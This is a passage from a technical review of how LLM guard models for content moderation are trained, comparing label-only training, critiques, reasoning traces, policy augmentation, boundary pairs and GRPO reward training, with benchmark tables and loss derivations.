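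Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words within each rationale. When the rationale came before the label, average accuracy dropped to 32.7%. When it came after the label, accuracy was still 72.0%, so the shuffled words gave most of the benefit. A few words were enough if they were the ones that had most influenced the label in an already trained model. Words picked with Word2Vec, a method for measuring how similar words are, gave no benefit. It seems that a rationale after the label works mainly by pointing to what matters in the question, and doesn't need to contain an argument. But these were small models answering questions without a written policy. Shuffled words may be less useful when a verdict depends on which clause of a rule modifies which.

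### Teachers that already know the answer

Writing critiques by hand is slow, so developers usually have a larger model write them. They show this teacher model the content and the correct label, and ask it to explain the label. *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the teacher, and *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama3-70B for English and Qwen-72B for Chinese.

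A teacher model that is given the label writes a justification for it, which need not show how to find the label. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a DeepSeek model's explanation of why a conversation about riding the subway without paying is unsafe. The assigned category covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The model describes fare evasion as theft, but then tries to justify the assigned category by suggesting that a passenger who gets caught might resist. A guard model trained to imitate this text would learn a strained connection between fare evasion and violence.

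A teacher model may justify a wrong label as readily as a correct one. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) describes a model trained to write explanations that agree with an assigned label. When the label was wrong, the model gave incorrect reasoning to support it. The critique for a mislabelled training example can therefore add 150 tokens of argument for the wrong label.

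Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, gave their teacher model the correct labels and instructed it not to mention them. They checked 100 of its reasoning traces by hand and found that some mentioned the labels anyway, so they added filters to catch these. The filters make the traces look like independent reasoning, but the teacher still had the correct labels when it generated them.

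The alternative is to hide the label from the teacher and keep only the traces that reach the correct verdict. This discards the items the teacher gets wrong, which are often the ones a smaller model most needs help with.

### ThinkGuard's comparison with label-only training

ThinkGuard is one of the few guard models whose developers also trained a label-only version from the same base model and data. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on up to 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with human labels for harm categories. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model wrote the critiques. Each training example is a two-round conversation in which the model first gives its verdict and categories, then its critique.

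The loss has one term for the label $y$ and one for the critique tokens $c_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\sum_t \log p(c_t\mid x,y,c_{<t})$$

The two terms in this formula add up to the ordinary next-token loss for a label followed by a critique, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The formula gives the label no extra weight, so the dilution described above applies fully to ThinkGuard.

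The table shows F1 on four tests.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | Label-only training | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5% | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| ToxicChat | 43.4% | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Wen and colleagues emphasise the improvement over Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 81.2%, and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate categories, rose from 49.4% to 76.4%. Most of the gain came from the labels. Training on labels alone reached an accuracy of 79.1% and a macro F1 of 75.4%, so the critiques added about two points of accuracy and one point of macro F1. The label-only model scored 1.4 points higher on plain F1.

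The critiques helped more on datasets the model had not trained on. They added 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix, but made no real difference on OpenAI's dataset. The average gain across all four tests was 2.7 points. Each model has only one score, so a gap of one or two points could easily come from random variation in training, but a gap of 7.5 is harder to attribute to that. This pattern would make sense if critiques discouraged the model from relying on quirks of BeaverTails.

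Wen and colleagues also trained ThinkGuard to give the explanation before the label. With 15,000 examples, this lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% and macro F1 from 76.4% to 69.3%. The explanation-first model also did worse than the label-only model on accuracy, macro F1 and F1. Wen and colleagues conclude that giving the label first is consistently better, but with 9,000 examples the explanation-first model had a higher F1 than the label-first model, 71.0% against 69.9%.

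### The same pattern in other experiments

The ShieldLM and Safety-J experiments had the same three conditions. ShieldLM trained Qwen-14B-Chat on 13,252 pairs, and Safety-J trained InternLM2-7B-Chat on 19,030. The figures below are accuracies averaged over each study's tests, except ThinkGuard's, which are accuracies on BeaverTails alone.

| Study | Label only | Critique after label | Reasoning before label |
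|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (ShieldLM) | 77.1% | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Liu and colleagues (Safety-J) | 80.4% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Wen and colleagues (ThinkGuard) | 79.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| Wadhwa and colleagues (common sense) | 64.9% | 73.2% | 69.9% |

Training on a critique placed after the label beat label-only training in every study, by between 2.1 and 8.3 points. Putting the critique first removed the benefit in all three moderation studies. The largest drop was on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues not used in training, where ShieldLM's score fell by 15.6 points and Safety-J's by 6.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their base model could not reproduce GPT-4's analyses well enough, so its own analyses led it to wrong verdicts. That would fit the problem with imitated traces described above.

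These results don't prove that guard models should always give the label first. ThinkGuard's base model was already trained to give the label first, which puts the other order at a disadvantage. The ShieldLM and Safety-J experiments used chat models from 2024 or earlier, before training models to reason at length became common. All three teams used traces from teachers that had been given the answer.

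### Training on reasoning traces

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA got better results by training the model to write out its reasoning before the label. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, once with labels alone and once with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. They tested both versions on standard safety benchmarks and on two tests with custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail, a different test from the DynaBench discussed earlier, includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA covers settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as games that allow slurs. The table shows F1 scores.

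| Training and use | Standard safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Full traces | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 84.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| One-sentence traces | 84.1% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Mixed training, verdict only | 84.7% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| Mixed training, trace then verdict | 84.6% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

**Data efficiency.** Sreedhar and colleagues found that a model trained on 5,000 reasoning traces did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained on the full dataset, and they conclude that reasoning models need far less data than models without reasoning. But they did not train a label-only model on 5,000 examples, and it might also have matched its full-data score. ThinkGuard compares both kinds of model on smaller samples. Training on critiques gave only a slight lead with 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and the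 lead grew with more data, whereas greater data efficiency would predict that it would shrink.

Five hundred traces were nearly enough only when a model trained on them many times. The model that scored 82.8% on standard benchmarks made fifty passes over its 500 traces. Models that trained on 500 traces for the same number of passes as the other models averaged 74.6%, lower than the 77.4% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Fifty passes over 500 traces is as much training as five passes over 5,000, so the result shows that repetition can replace some variety.

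**Trace length.** The original traces averaged about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to shorten them to one sentence of about 15 tokens, which did not lower scores on standard benchmarks but lowered the CoSA score by 4.5 points. Compared with the label-only model, full traces increased the time per item by 171%, and one-sentence traces increased it by 35%. One-sentence traces are therefore the better choice for ordinary harm categories if the model reasons at all.

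**Reasoning in training and in use.** The mixed training separates the effect of training on reasoning traces from the effect of writing them in use, which most experiments combine. A random half of the examples had traces and the other half had only labels, and a marker in the prompt indicated which kind of answer to give. In verdict-only mode, the model beat the label-only model by 1.5 points on standard benchmarks, so training on traces improved verdicts even when the model wrote no trace. Writing the trace gave no further gain on those benchmarks but added 3.3 points on CoSA.

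Reasoning seemed to matter most for custom policies, but nearly all of the evidence comes from CoSA, where the full-trace model led the label-only model by 6.4 points, compared with half a point on DynaGuardrail. When the full-trace model took the CoSA test four times, its score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the gap is probably real for this pair of models. It is unknown whether a second training run would reproduce it.

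When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on standard benchmarks but only 0.3 on custom policies overall, because a gain of 1.9 points on CoSA came with a loss of 1.4 on DynaGuardrail. These figures don't support their statement that reasoning helped this model particularly on custom policies. One-sentence traces also did slightly better than full ones on the custom policies. So the evidence that long traces help with custom policies comes mainly from one base model and one test.

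Sreedhar and colleagues also improved results by adding training dialogues from a dataset in which each conversation has its own instructions about permitted topics. This raised Llama's CoSA score from 86.2% to 90.9%, a slightly larger gain than full traces had given over one-sentence traces. It raised Gemma's custom-policy average by 1.1 points.

### Whether reasoning causes the gain

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against reasoning, comparing models with and without it on the same base. At 1.24 billion and 3 billion parameters, reasoning before the verdict did not measurably improve accuracy, and inference took about a hundred times as much compute. The reasoning model changed its initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and mostly justified the answer it would have given anyway. If every change were a correction, accuracy would rise by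 about five points. If three in five were corrections and the rest introduced errors, it would rise by about one point.

This agrees with the NVIDIA finding that writing the trace does not improve scores on standard benchmarks. The two studies differ on whether training on traces helps. NVIDIA's model was larger, at eight billion parameters, and its 1.5-point gain is small enough that another study could miss it.

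Some recent systems train on written reasoning but don't produce it when classifying. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that trains on explanations of intent and risk but outputs only labels. It outperforms several guard models twice its size, but its training also included hard cases and preference optimisation, so the explanations may not account for all of its advantage. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) first trains a model on written rationales, then compresses them into internal steps that the model doesn't write out.

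Extra information from the teacher could also explain the gains. A label-only model gets one decision per example, while a model trained on critiques also gets a large model's account of what matters in the content. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of this extra information and of learning to explain. Wadhwa and colleagues' results with shuffled rationales suggest that the information matters more than learning to explain, at least when the label comes first.

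When Zhang and colleagues trained ShieldLM on analyses from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points but stayed 3.2 points above label-only training. GPT-3.5 was a worse judge than the label-only model on all four tests, so the student can't simply have learned better verdicts from its teacher. A mediocre judge given the correct label can still point to the relevant part of a message, and this seems to be much of what a critique contributes. It is also a good reason to show the teacher the label, even though this sometimes leads to strained justifications.

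A cleaner test would omit the larger teacher. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* trains on traces it generates itself. If such a model beat a label-only version with the same base, labels and amount of training, the gain could not come from a stronger model's knowledge. The same paper reports that existing reasoning-based guard models do not consistently outperform ones without reasoning.

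None of this shows that training on critiques makes a guard model use the policy in its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Safety-J on 100 cases, each with its own rule, and accuracy rose from 59% to 88% when they put the rule in the prompt. They did not test the label-only version on these cases, so the ability to use the rule may have come from the base model. A model trained on a single policy can learn to write "the kitchen-tool exemption applies" from the listing alone, just as it can learn the label. If it does, a critique that quotes the rule correctly shows only that the model has memorized the rule.

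## Supervised training in which the policy changes

Developers can discourage a guard model from memorising its rules by training it on the same content under policies that require different verdicts. Only the training data has to change, so the objective can remain next-token prediction on a short label.

### Why training on one policy lets the model ignore it

If every training example has the policy "No blades, except kitchen tools", a model can learn to label the listing "Selling my chef's knife, $40" as "safe" without using the written exception.

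Now add a second example, with the same listing under the policy "No blades" and the label "violating". A model that ignores the policy has to give "safe" the same probability *q* in both examples, so its total loss is

$$-\log q-\log(1-q)\;\ge\;2\log 2\approx 1.39$$

A model that ignores the policy can do no better than *q* = 0.5, which is a coin flip. A model that uses the policy and gives each correct label a probability of 0.98 has a total loss of 0.04.

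The same comparison works for a whole dataset. Let *Y* be the label, *C* the content and *P* the policy. The average loss of a model that ignores the policy cannot fall below *H(Y|C)*, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the content is known. For a model that uses both, the minimum is *H(Y|C,P)*. The difference is the most that reading the policy can save:

$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,P)=I(Y;P\mid C)$$

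The most that reading the policy can reduce the average loss is zero if the data contain only one policy, and 0.69 per example if every item appears equally often with each label. If nine policies out of ten make an item safe, a model can answer "safe" with a probability of 0.9 without reading the policy, and its average loss is 0.33. Balanced data therefore roughly double the possible reduction.

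A model can still use the policy without understanding it. It could fit both knife examples by learning that the word "except" means "safe". Crossed sets of policies and items guard against the same shortcut in testing. If the training data contains only a few policies, the model could also recognise each one by its opening words and recall memorised verdicts. Developers need to train on many different policies to make this harder, and test on policies held out of training to find out whether it happened.

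### Ways to change the policy

A developer can make several kinds of change to a policy whose third rule is "No blades". After each change, someone has to work out the label again.

| Change | New text | Verdict for the chef's knife |
|---|---|---|
| None | R3: "No blades" | violating, R3 |
| Delete the rule | (the other rules remain) | safe |
| Add an exception | R3: "No blades, except kitchen tools" | safe |
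| Edit the definition | R3: "No blades longer than 15 cm" | unclear |
| Reword | R3: "Sellers may not list bladed items" | violating, R3 |
| Reorder and renumber | R7: "No blades" | violating, R7 |

The edited definition shows why a developer can't simply reverse the old label. The listing doesn't give the knife's length, so it has no correct label under the new policy, and the developer should drop the example.

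Training on reworded and reordered policies is useful even though the verdict stays the same. If every altered policy reversed the verdict, a model could learn that unfamiliar wording means a different answer. Renumbering the rules also stops the model from memorising what "R3" stands for.

The most direct method is to train on boundary pairs, in which the same item appears once under a policy that blocks it and once under a policy that allows it. Policy-swap tests use pairs of the same form. Developers have used language models to produce the new labels, or have expressed policies as logical rules that a program can evaluate. SingGuard and AdaGuard also change the policies during training, but they combine this with a reward.

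### Deleting categories and editing definitions

In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) started with Aegis 2.0, an existing dataset that, like many training sets, has a fixed policy. Its labels cover twelve harm categories. They kept 24,096 of its training prompts after removing duplicates and invalid ones. They then made one altered copy of each example and trained on the originals and copies together, 48,192 examples in all. They call this method Augmented Policy Training (APT).

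**Category deletion** removes between one and five categories from the policy at random and renumbers the rest. If a prompt about injecting drugs violates S5, and deletion removes S2 and S4, the correct answer becomes "unsafe, S3". At least one violated category stays in the policy, so deletion never changes an unsafe prompt to safe, and the model has to read the list only to find the right number, not to decide whether the prompt is safe.

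**Guideline editing** turns safe prompts into unsafe ones by changing the policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a safe prompt and either extends the definition of an existing category to prohibit it or writes a new category that does. For example, when a prompt asks for a list of perverse words to call someone, Claude extends the harassment category to ban requests for lists of insults. It leaves the policy unchanged for prompts it considers entirely benign. This produced 7,752 altered examples, of which 4,788 have a new category.

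Some of the new labels look doubtful. Claude wrote a category for the question of whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. The category bans, among other things, advocacy for eating endangered animals or pets. The question is now labeled "unsafe", though it doesn't clearly advocate anything.

Liu and colleagues edited policies in only one direction because they thought a model would make more mistakes when rewriting a policy to permit harmful content. As a result, only about a third of the prompts appear with both verdicts. By the measure above, reading the policy can lower the average loss on the safe-or-unsafe decision by at most 0.22 per example, compared with 0.69 for boundary pairs. The edited copies also raise the share of unsafe examples from 51% to 67%, which could make a model flag more content even if it ignores the policy.

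The trained models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, were tested on four benchmarks. Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate use familiar harm categories, while Do-Not-Answer mixes familiar and new ones. FinancialRisk has eight policies for financial services. AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer contain only unsafe prompts, so the table gives recall for them and F1 for the other two. The last column shows how well the models named the violated category.

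| Model and training | Aegis | AILuminate (recall) | Do-Not-Answer (recall) | FinancialRisk | FinancialRisk, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untuned | 72% | 99% | 95% | 54% | 19% |
| Llama 1B, fixed policy | 87% | 83% | 62% | 71% | 2% |
| Llama 1B, APT | 87% | 92% | 78% | 83% | 39% |
| Gemma 2B, untuned | 82% | 81% | 74% | 81% | 19% |
| Gemma 2B, fixed policy | 87% | 83% | 64% | 75% | 1% |
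| Gemma 2B, APT | 87% | 88% | 57% | 80% | 34% |

The category scores fit the shortcut argument well. After training under a fixed policy, both models named Aegis categories with an F1 of 80% but almost never named the right financial category. APT raised the financial scores to 39% and 34% and lowered the Aegis scores by only one or two points.

The results for the safe-or-unsafe decision are less consistent. APT improved Llama's F1 on FinancialRisk by 12 points over fixed-policy training. For Gemma, it only recovered the F1 that fixed-policy training had lost, since the untuned model already scored 81%. On Do-Not-Answer, APT lowered Gemma's recall by 7 points.

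Liu and colleagues stress that the one-billion-parameter APT model is as good as existing guard models of about eight billion parameters on unseen policies. At deciding whether a financial prompt was unsafe, APT scored 83%, the same as Granite Guardian and higher than ShieldGemma-9B (70%) and Llama Guard 3 (65%). But at naming the category, APT scored only 39%, lower than ShieldGemma-9B (62%) and Llama Guard 3 (53%).

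They also compared five existing guard models with the general-purpose models they were built on. The general-purpose model did better on the safe-or-unsafe decision in FinancialRisk in four of the five pairs, which they take as evidence that the guard models had overfitted to their training policies. However, the guard model did better at naming the category in four of the five pairs.

FinancialRisk is also not completely unseen, because the researchers used 800 of its examples as validation data while developing the models, and their choices may favour it. They later tested Llama on AIR-BENCH 2024, which draws its categories from government regulations and company policies. Recall was 90% without fine-tuning, 60% with fixed-policy training and 77% with APT. The benchmark has only unsafe prompts, so high recall may just mean that a model flags a lot of prompts. F1 for naming the category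 was 6% without fine-tuning, 9% with fixed-policy training and 23% with APT.

The ablations on FinancialRisk help explain where the gain came from.

| Llama 1B trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 99% | 55% | 71% |
| Original examples, duplicated | 99% | 51% | 67% |
| With shuffled categories | 99% | 58% | 73% |
| With category deletion | 98% | 64% | 77% |
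| With guideline editing | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| With deletion and editing | 90% | 78% | 83% |

Duplicating the data did not help, so the gain does not come from extra training. Category deletion helped even though it never changed a verdict between safe and unsafe. Adding shuffling to deletion and editing left F1 at 83%.

Guideline editing failed when used alone, probably because its data labels every prompt "unsafe" when the policy differs from the standard Aegis text. A model can learn from this that an unfamiliar policy means a violation, and every policy in FinancialRisk is unfamiliar. Category deletion weakens this shortcut by adding 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies, but doesn't remove it, because policies with a thirteenth category still always come with the label "unsafe".

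The model trained with editing alone had 50% precision, flagging all the violations and about as many safe prompts. Liu and colleagues say it flagged every prompt, but their figures suggest otherwise. Untuned Llama had 38% precision at 98% recall, so at most about 39% of the test prompts can be violations, and flagging every prompt would give a precision no higher than that.

### Training on contradictory policies

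*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), from the content-classifier company Zentropi, describes contradictory example training. The model learns from sets of examples in which the same post has different labels under different policies. The labels change in both directions.

Each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, has a moderately strict policy and four variants of it, from very permissive to very strict. The variants add or remove banned categories and exceptions. In some areas, every policy also has three to five variants with smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. An area with both kinds of variant has about 15 to 25 policies, and each policy has its own labels for the same posts.

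The method depends on clear policies. If a policy only bans "offensive content about protected groups", a model can do well by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore tested each draft policy by having Claude 3 Opus reword it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, and revised the policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 90%.

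This procedure finds unclear wording efficiently and spares people from reading most of the posts. But it shows only that one labelling system is consistent with itself. Elsewhere, Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the threshold as agreement among humans, which the procedure doesn't measure. If SafetyKit misreads both versions the same way, the wrong label goes into the training data without review.

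A fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B takes a policy and a post as input and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. On its developers' own test set, with policies and posts held out of training, it had a higher F1 than GPT-4o on hate speech (91% against 87%) and toxic speech (90% against 75%). The two tied on self-harm at 88%. The fine-tuned model scored lowest on harassment, at 73%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

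The claim that the model cannot succeed through memorised patterns is too strong. Most of the variants lie on a scale from permissive to strict, so a model could estimate how extreme a post is and how strict the policy sounds, then compare the two, without working out any definition. A model that did this would make errors on the smaller variants, but those cover only some of the areas. The held-out policies are variants from the same seven areas, so testing on them doesn't rule out this shortcut either.

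Chakrabarti and colleagues also did not train a version without contradictory examples or report how the untuned Gemma model scored. On Ethos, an outside hate-speech dataset, their model and GPT-4o both reached 84%, while two fixed-policy models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, reached 83% and 82%. Ethos uses an ordinary definition of hate speech, so it barely tests whether a model can follow unusual ones.

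According to the model card for the successor model, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (May 2026), training raised average F1 from the base model's 76% to 81%, with higher precision and the same recall. GPT-5.4 scored 78% on the same test. F1 rose most on toxic speech, from 65% to 80%, and violence, from 63% to 75%, but fell by five points on drugs and six on sexual content. Zentropi's toxicity policy is unusual in covering only incivility towards other people in the conversation, so the improvement on toxic speech is some evidence that the model follows the policy's wording.

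All of these figures come from the developer's own policies and labels, and the scores depend heavily on the labels. The original CoPE model, for example, scored 90% on toxic speech in the 2025 paper but 77% on the relabelled test set in the new model card. Zentropi says the new model's main improvement is its ability to follow different policies on the same content, but it has put off publishing the benchmark for that ability.

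### Boundary pairs for images

*PolicyShiftGuard* comes closest to a direct test of the shortcut argument, because it both trains on changing policies and scores the results in pairs. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 test cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. Each image appears with seven to eight prompts on average, and 262 of the images appear with both verdicts.

To produce the labels, three multimodal models answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a recognisable face or an identity card. The researchers took the majority answer to each question and wrote every policy as a logical rule over these answers, so a program can determine whether an image violates a policy. For example, a privacy policy for social media blocks identity documents and contact details, while one for street-view maps also blocks faces and licence plates, so an ordinary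 selfie passes the first and violates the second. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and an image is unsafe if any of them blocks it.

Human reviewers who saw the answers judged 95% of the test cases sound. People who decided without seeing the answers were right 88% to 90% of the time.

Stage 1 uses only next-token training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters on 3,000 examples with 16 policies. The reference answer is "false" for a safe image, or "true" and a category number for an unsafe one. They shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers at random, and adjusted the category number in the answer to match.

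**Stage 2** uses 3,816 examples in 1,908 boundary pairs, with additional policies that appear in neither half of the test. This stage is still supervised, since the model never generates answers for a reward, but next-token prediction is only one of four terms in the loss. Two others strengthen the choice between "true" and "false" and the choice of category. The fourth compares the two halves of a pair:

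$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\;m-[\,s(x,p_{\text{block}})-s(x,p_{\text{pass}})\,]\big)$$

Here *s* is the model's score for "true", *x* is the image and *m* is a margin. The term is zero when the score under the blocking policy is at least *m* higher than the score under the passing policy. If the score is the sum of a part that depends only on the image and a part that also depends on the policy, the first part is the same under both policies and cancels out, so the model can reduce the term only by responding to the policy.

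In the table, "familiar" policies are those from stage 1, tested on new images. The paired score counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right.

| Model | F1, familiar | Paired score, familiar | F1, held-out | Paired score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untuned | 29.0% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| 7B, stage 1 | 87.8% | 83.1% | 57.9% | 57.5% |
| 7B, stage 2 | 86.8% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
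| 3B, untuned | 65.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
| 3B, stage 1 | 85.2% | 76.2% | 46.4% | 52.2% |
| 3B, stage 2 | 85.6% | 79.0% | 47.8% | 50.5% |

Next-token training, in stage 1, produced nearly all of the improvement. Averaged over the two halves of the test, the 7B model's paired score rose from 4.8% to 70.3% in stage 1, then to 72.1% in stage 2. Its average F1 rose from 20.6% to 72.9%, then to 76.9%. For this model, stage 2 mainly raised accuracy on new policies while lowering it on familiar ones. Stage 2 hardly changed the 3B model.

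Randomizing the order and identifiers during fine-tuning, rather than keeping them fixed, raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its paired score on held-out policies by 9.7 points. Fine-tuning with them fixed must therefore have reached a paired score of about 67%, three points below the full two-stage method. Each version was trained only once, so the three-point gap could be due to chance.

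The most surprising result came from removing the pair term in stage 2. Average F1 fell to 59.2% for the 7B model and 56.1% for the 3B model, well below their scores after stage 1, even though the data were still perfectly balanced boundary pairs, as recommended under the shortcut argument. Under that argument, a model must use the policy to reach the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 in both halves of a pair, it can quickly reduce its loss by moving both towards 0.5. A short second stage may have weakened the models' verdicts this way before they learned to separate the pairs, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

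Training the 7B model in stage 1 to write a short explanation before its answer gave an average F1 of 64.0%, compared with 72.9% when it was trained to give only the answer. The researchers had generated the explanations from the correct answers, a method with the weaknesses described earlier. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score only to 64.6%. They did not try reinforcement learning on the answer-only model, so these results provide little evidence about whether it would have improved that model.

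### Where changing the policies is not enough

Next-token training can teach a model to change its verdict when the policy changes. The paired scores in PolicyShiftGuard are hard to explain otherwise, since a model that ignored the policy would score zero. It is less certain how much of this comes from varying the policies during training, because PolicyShiftGuard does not include the same model trained under a fixed policy. APT includes that comparison but does not test whether verdicts change when the policy is swapped.

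The gains are smaller when new policies differ more from the training policies. In FinancialRisk, the APT model missed 7% of violations of the rule on personal information, which resembles an Aegis category. It missed 45% of violations of the rule on impartiality in financial services, compared with 92% for the model trained on a fixed policy, and 50% of violations involving confidential disclosure, compared with 74%.

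General-purpose models can still do better on unfamiliar policies. On the held-out half of PolicyShiftBench, Gemini 3 Flash was 78.3% accurate, compared with 69.9% for the trained 7B model. Its paired score was lower, at 55.9%, and it took about 36 times as long per image.

The clearest failure in *PolicyShiftGuard* involves a held-out privacy policy for a bank's identity checks. The policy accepts images of identity documents or bank cards and blocks everything else, including selfies and landscapes. On the 150 cases under this policy, the 7B model was right 15.3% of the time and the 3B model 10.7%, while Gemini reached 92.0%. The 7B model's accuracy on held-out policies in the other six categories was about 80%.

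The training data explain this failure well. The four privacy policies in them differ on faces, licence plates and QR codes, but all four block identity documents and pass images without any personal information. These two verdicts never changed, so the models could memorise them just as they could memorise a single fixed policy.

The paired score probably misses this failure. The held-out half has only one privacy policy, so switching privacy policies there cannot reverse a verdict. This may also explain why the 7B model's paired score on held-out policies, 70.4%, is slightly higher than its accuracy, even though getting both verdicts in a pair right is harder than getting one right.

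A developer can look for such gaps before training by listing the verdicts that each kind of content receives across all the policies. Any kind that always gets the same verdict needs a policy that gives it the opposite verdict. For the marketplace, the developer might add a policy for a kitchen-supply shop that prohibits all listings except those for kitchen tools.

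## Rewarding correct verdicts under a fixed policy

The alternative to imitating reference answers is to reward the model's own answers when their verdicts are correct. Most early experiments with this approach used one policy, or one list of harm categories, throughout training. Keeping the policy fixed makes it easier to see what the reward itself changes.

### One-token verdicts

Suppose a guard model answers with a single token and gives the correct verdict a probability of *p*. Let *z* be the correct label's score minus the other label's score, so that *p* = 1/(1+e^(−z)). As noted earlier, next-token training then maximises log *p*, while a reward of 1 or 0 maximises *p* itself. The two objectives push on *z* with different strengths:

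$$\frac{d\log p}{dz}=1-p\qquad\qquad\frac{dp}{dz}=p\,(1-p)$$

| Probability of the correct verdict | Push from next-token training | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Both objectives push the model in the same direction, but the reward's gradient is always *p* times the next-token gradient, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the labelled verdict. The two gradients are almost equal when the model is mostly right, but when it is confidently wrong, with *p* at 0.01, the next-token gradient is a hundred times larger. Next-token training therefore has the most effect on the examples the model gets most wrong, while the reward has the most effect on those where the model is undecided. This makes training on the reward slow to correct serious mistakes when the labels are right, but also slow to teach the model an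 error when a label is wrong.

When the verdict is a single token, the model's output already contains *p*, so ordinary training can maximise it directly, without reinforcement learning. A developer needs to sample answers only when the model writes something before the verdict.

### Adding a reasoning trace

Let *r* be a reasoning trace and *v* a verdict. Imitation uses one reference trace *r\** and the correct verdict *v\**, and maximises

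$$\log p(r^*\mid x)+\log p(v^*\mid x,r^*)$$

The expected reward adds up the probability of the correct verdict over every trace the model could write:

$$\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(v^*\mid x,r)$$

For the chef's knife on the marketplace that exempts kitchen tools, the reference trace might read "A chef's knife is a blade, but kitchen tools are exempt." A model that would have written "This is for cooking, so the exemption covers it" has a high loss under imitation because its words differ from the reference. It gets the full reward when only the verdict is scored, but so does a model that writes "The price is reasonable, so nothing is wrong here" and then answers "safe".

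Nobody can add up all possible traces, so the developer samples some. A standard identity makes this possible, with *y* standing for the whole answer, trace and verdict together:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient inside the brackets is the one next-token training would use if *y* were the reference answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, reward training therefore amounts to imitating the model's own successful answers. This lets the model practise reaching a verdict from reasoning it wrote itself, which training on the imitated traces described earlier does not.

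### One step of GRPO

In the form of GRPO that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, use at Meta, each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean *μ*, divided by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers the knife question eight times and two answers end in "safe". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A good sentence in a wrong answer therefore also becomes less likely.

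GRPO also limits how much the objective can gain from changing an answer's probability in one update, and it usually penalises drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues removed this penalty because their moderation models did better without it.

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model has a 1% chance of giving the correct verdict, all eight answers are wrong in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸). At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards. At 90%, about 43% do, nearly always because every answer is right.

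Dividing by the standard deviation somewhat strengthens the push on very hard and very easy examples. For a one-token verdict, a group with a share *m* of correct answers pushes *z* by √(m(1−m)). Averaged over groups of eight, the push is 0.46 at *p* = 0.5, 0.21 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.026 at *p* = 0.01, so an example that the model gets confidently wrong still has almost no effect.

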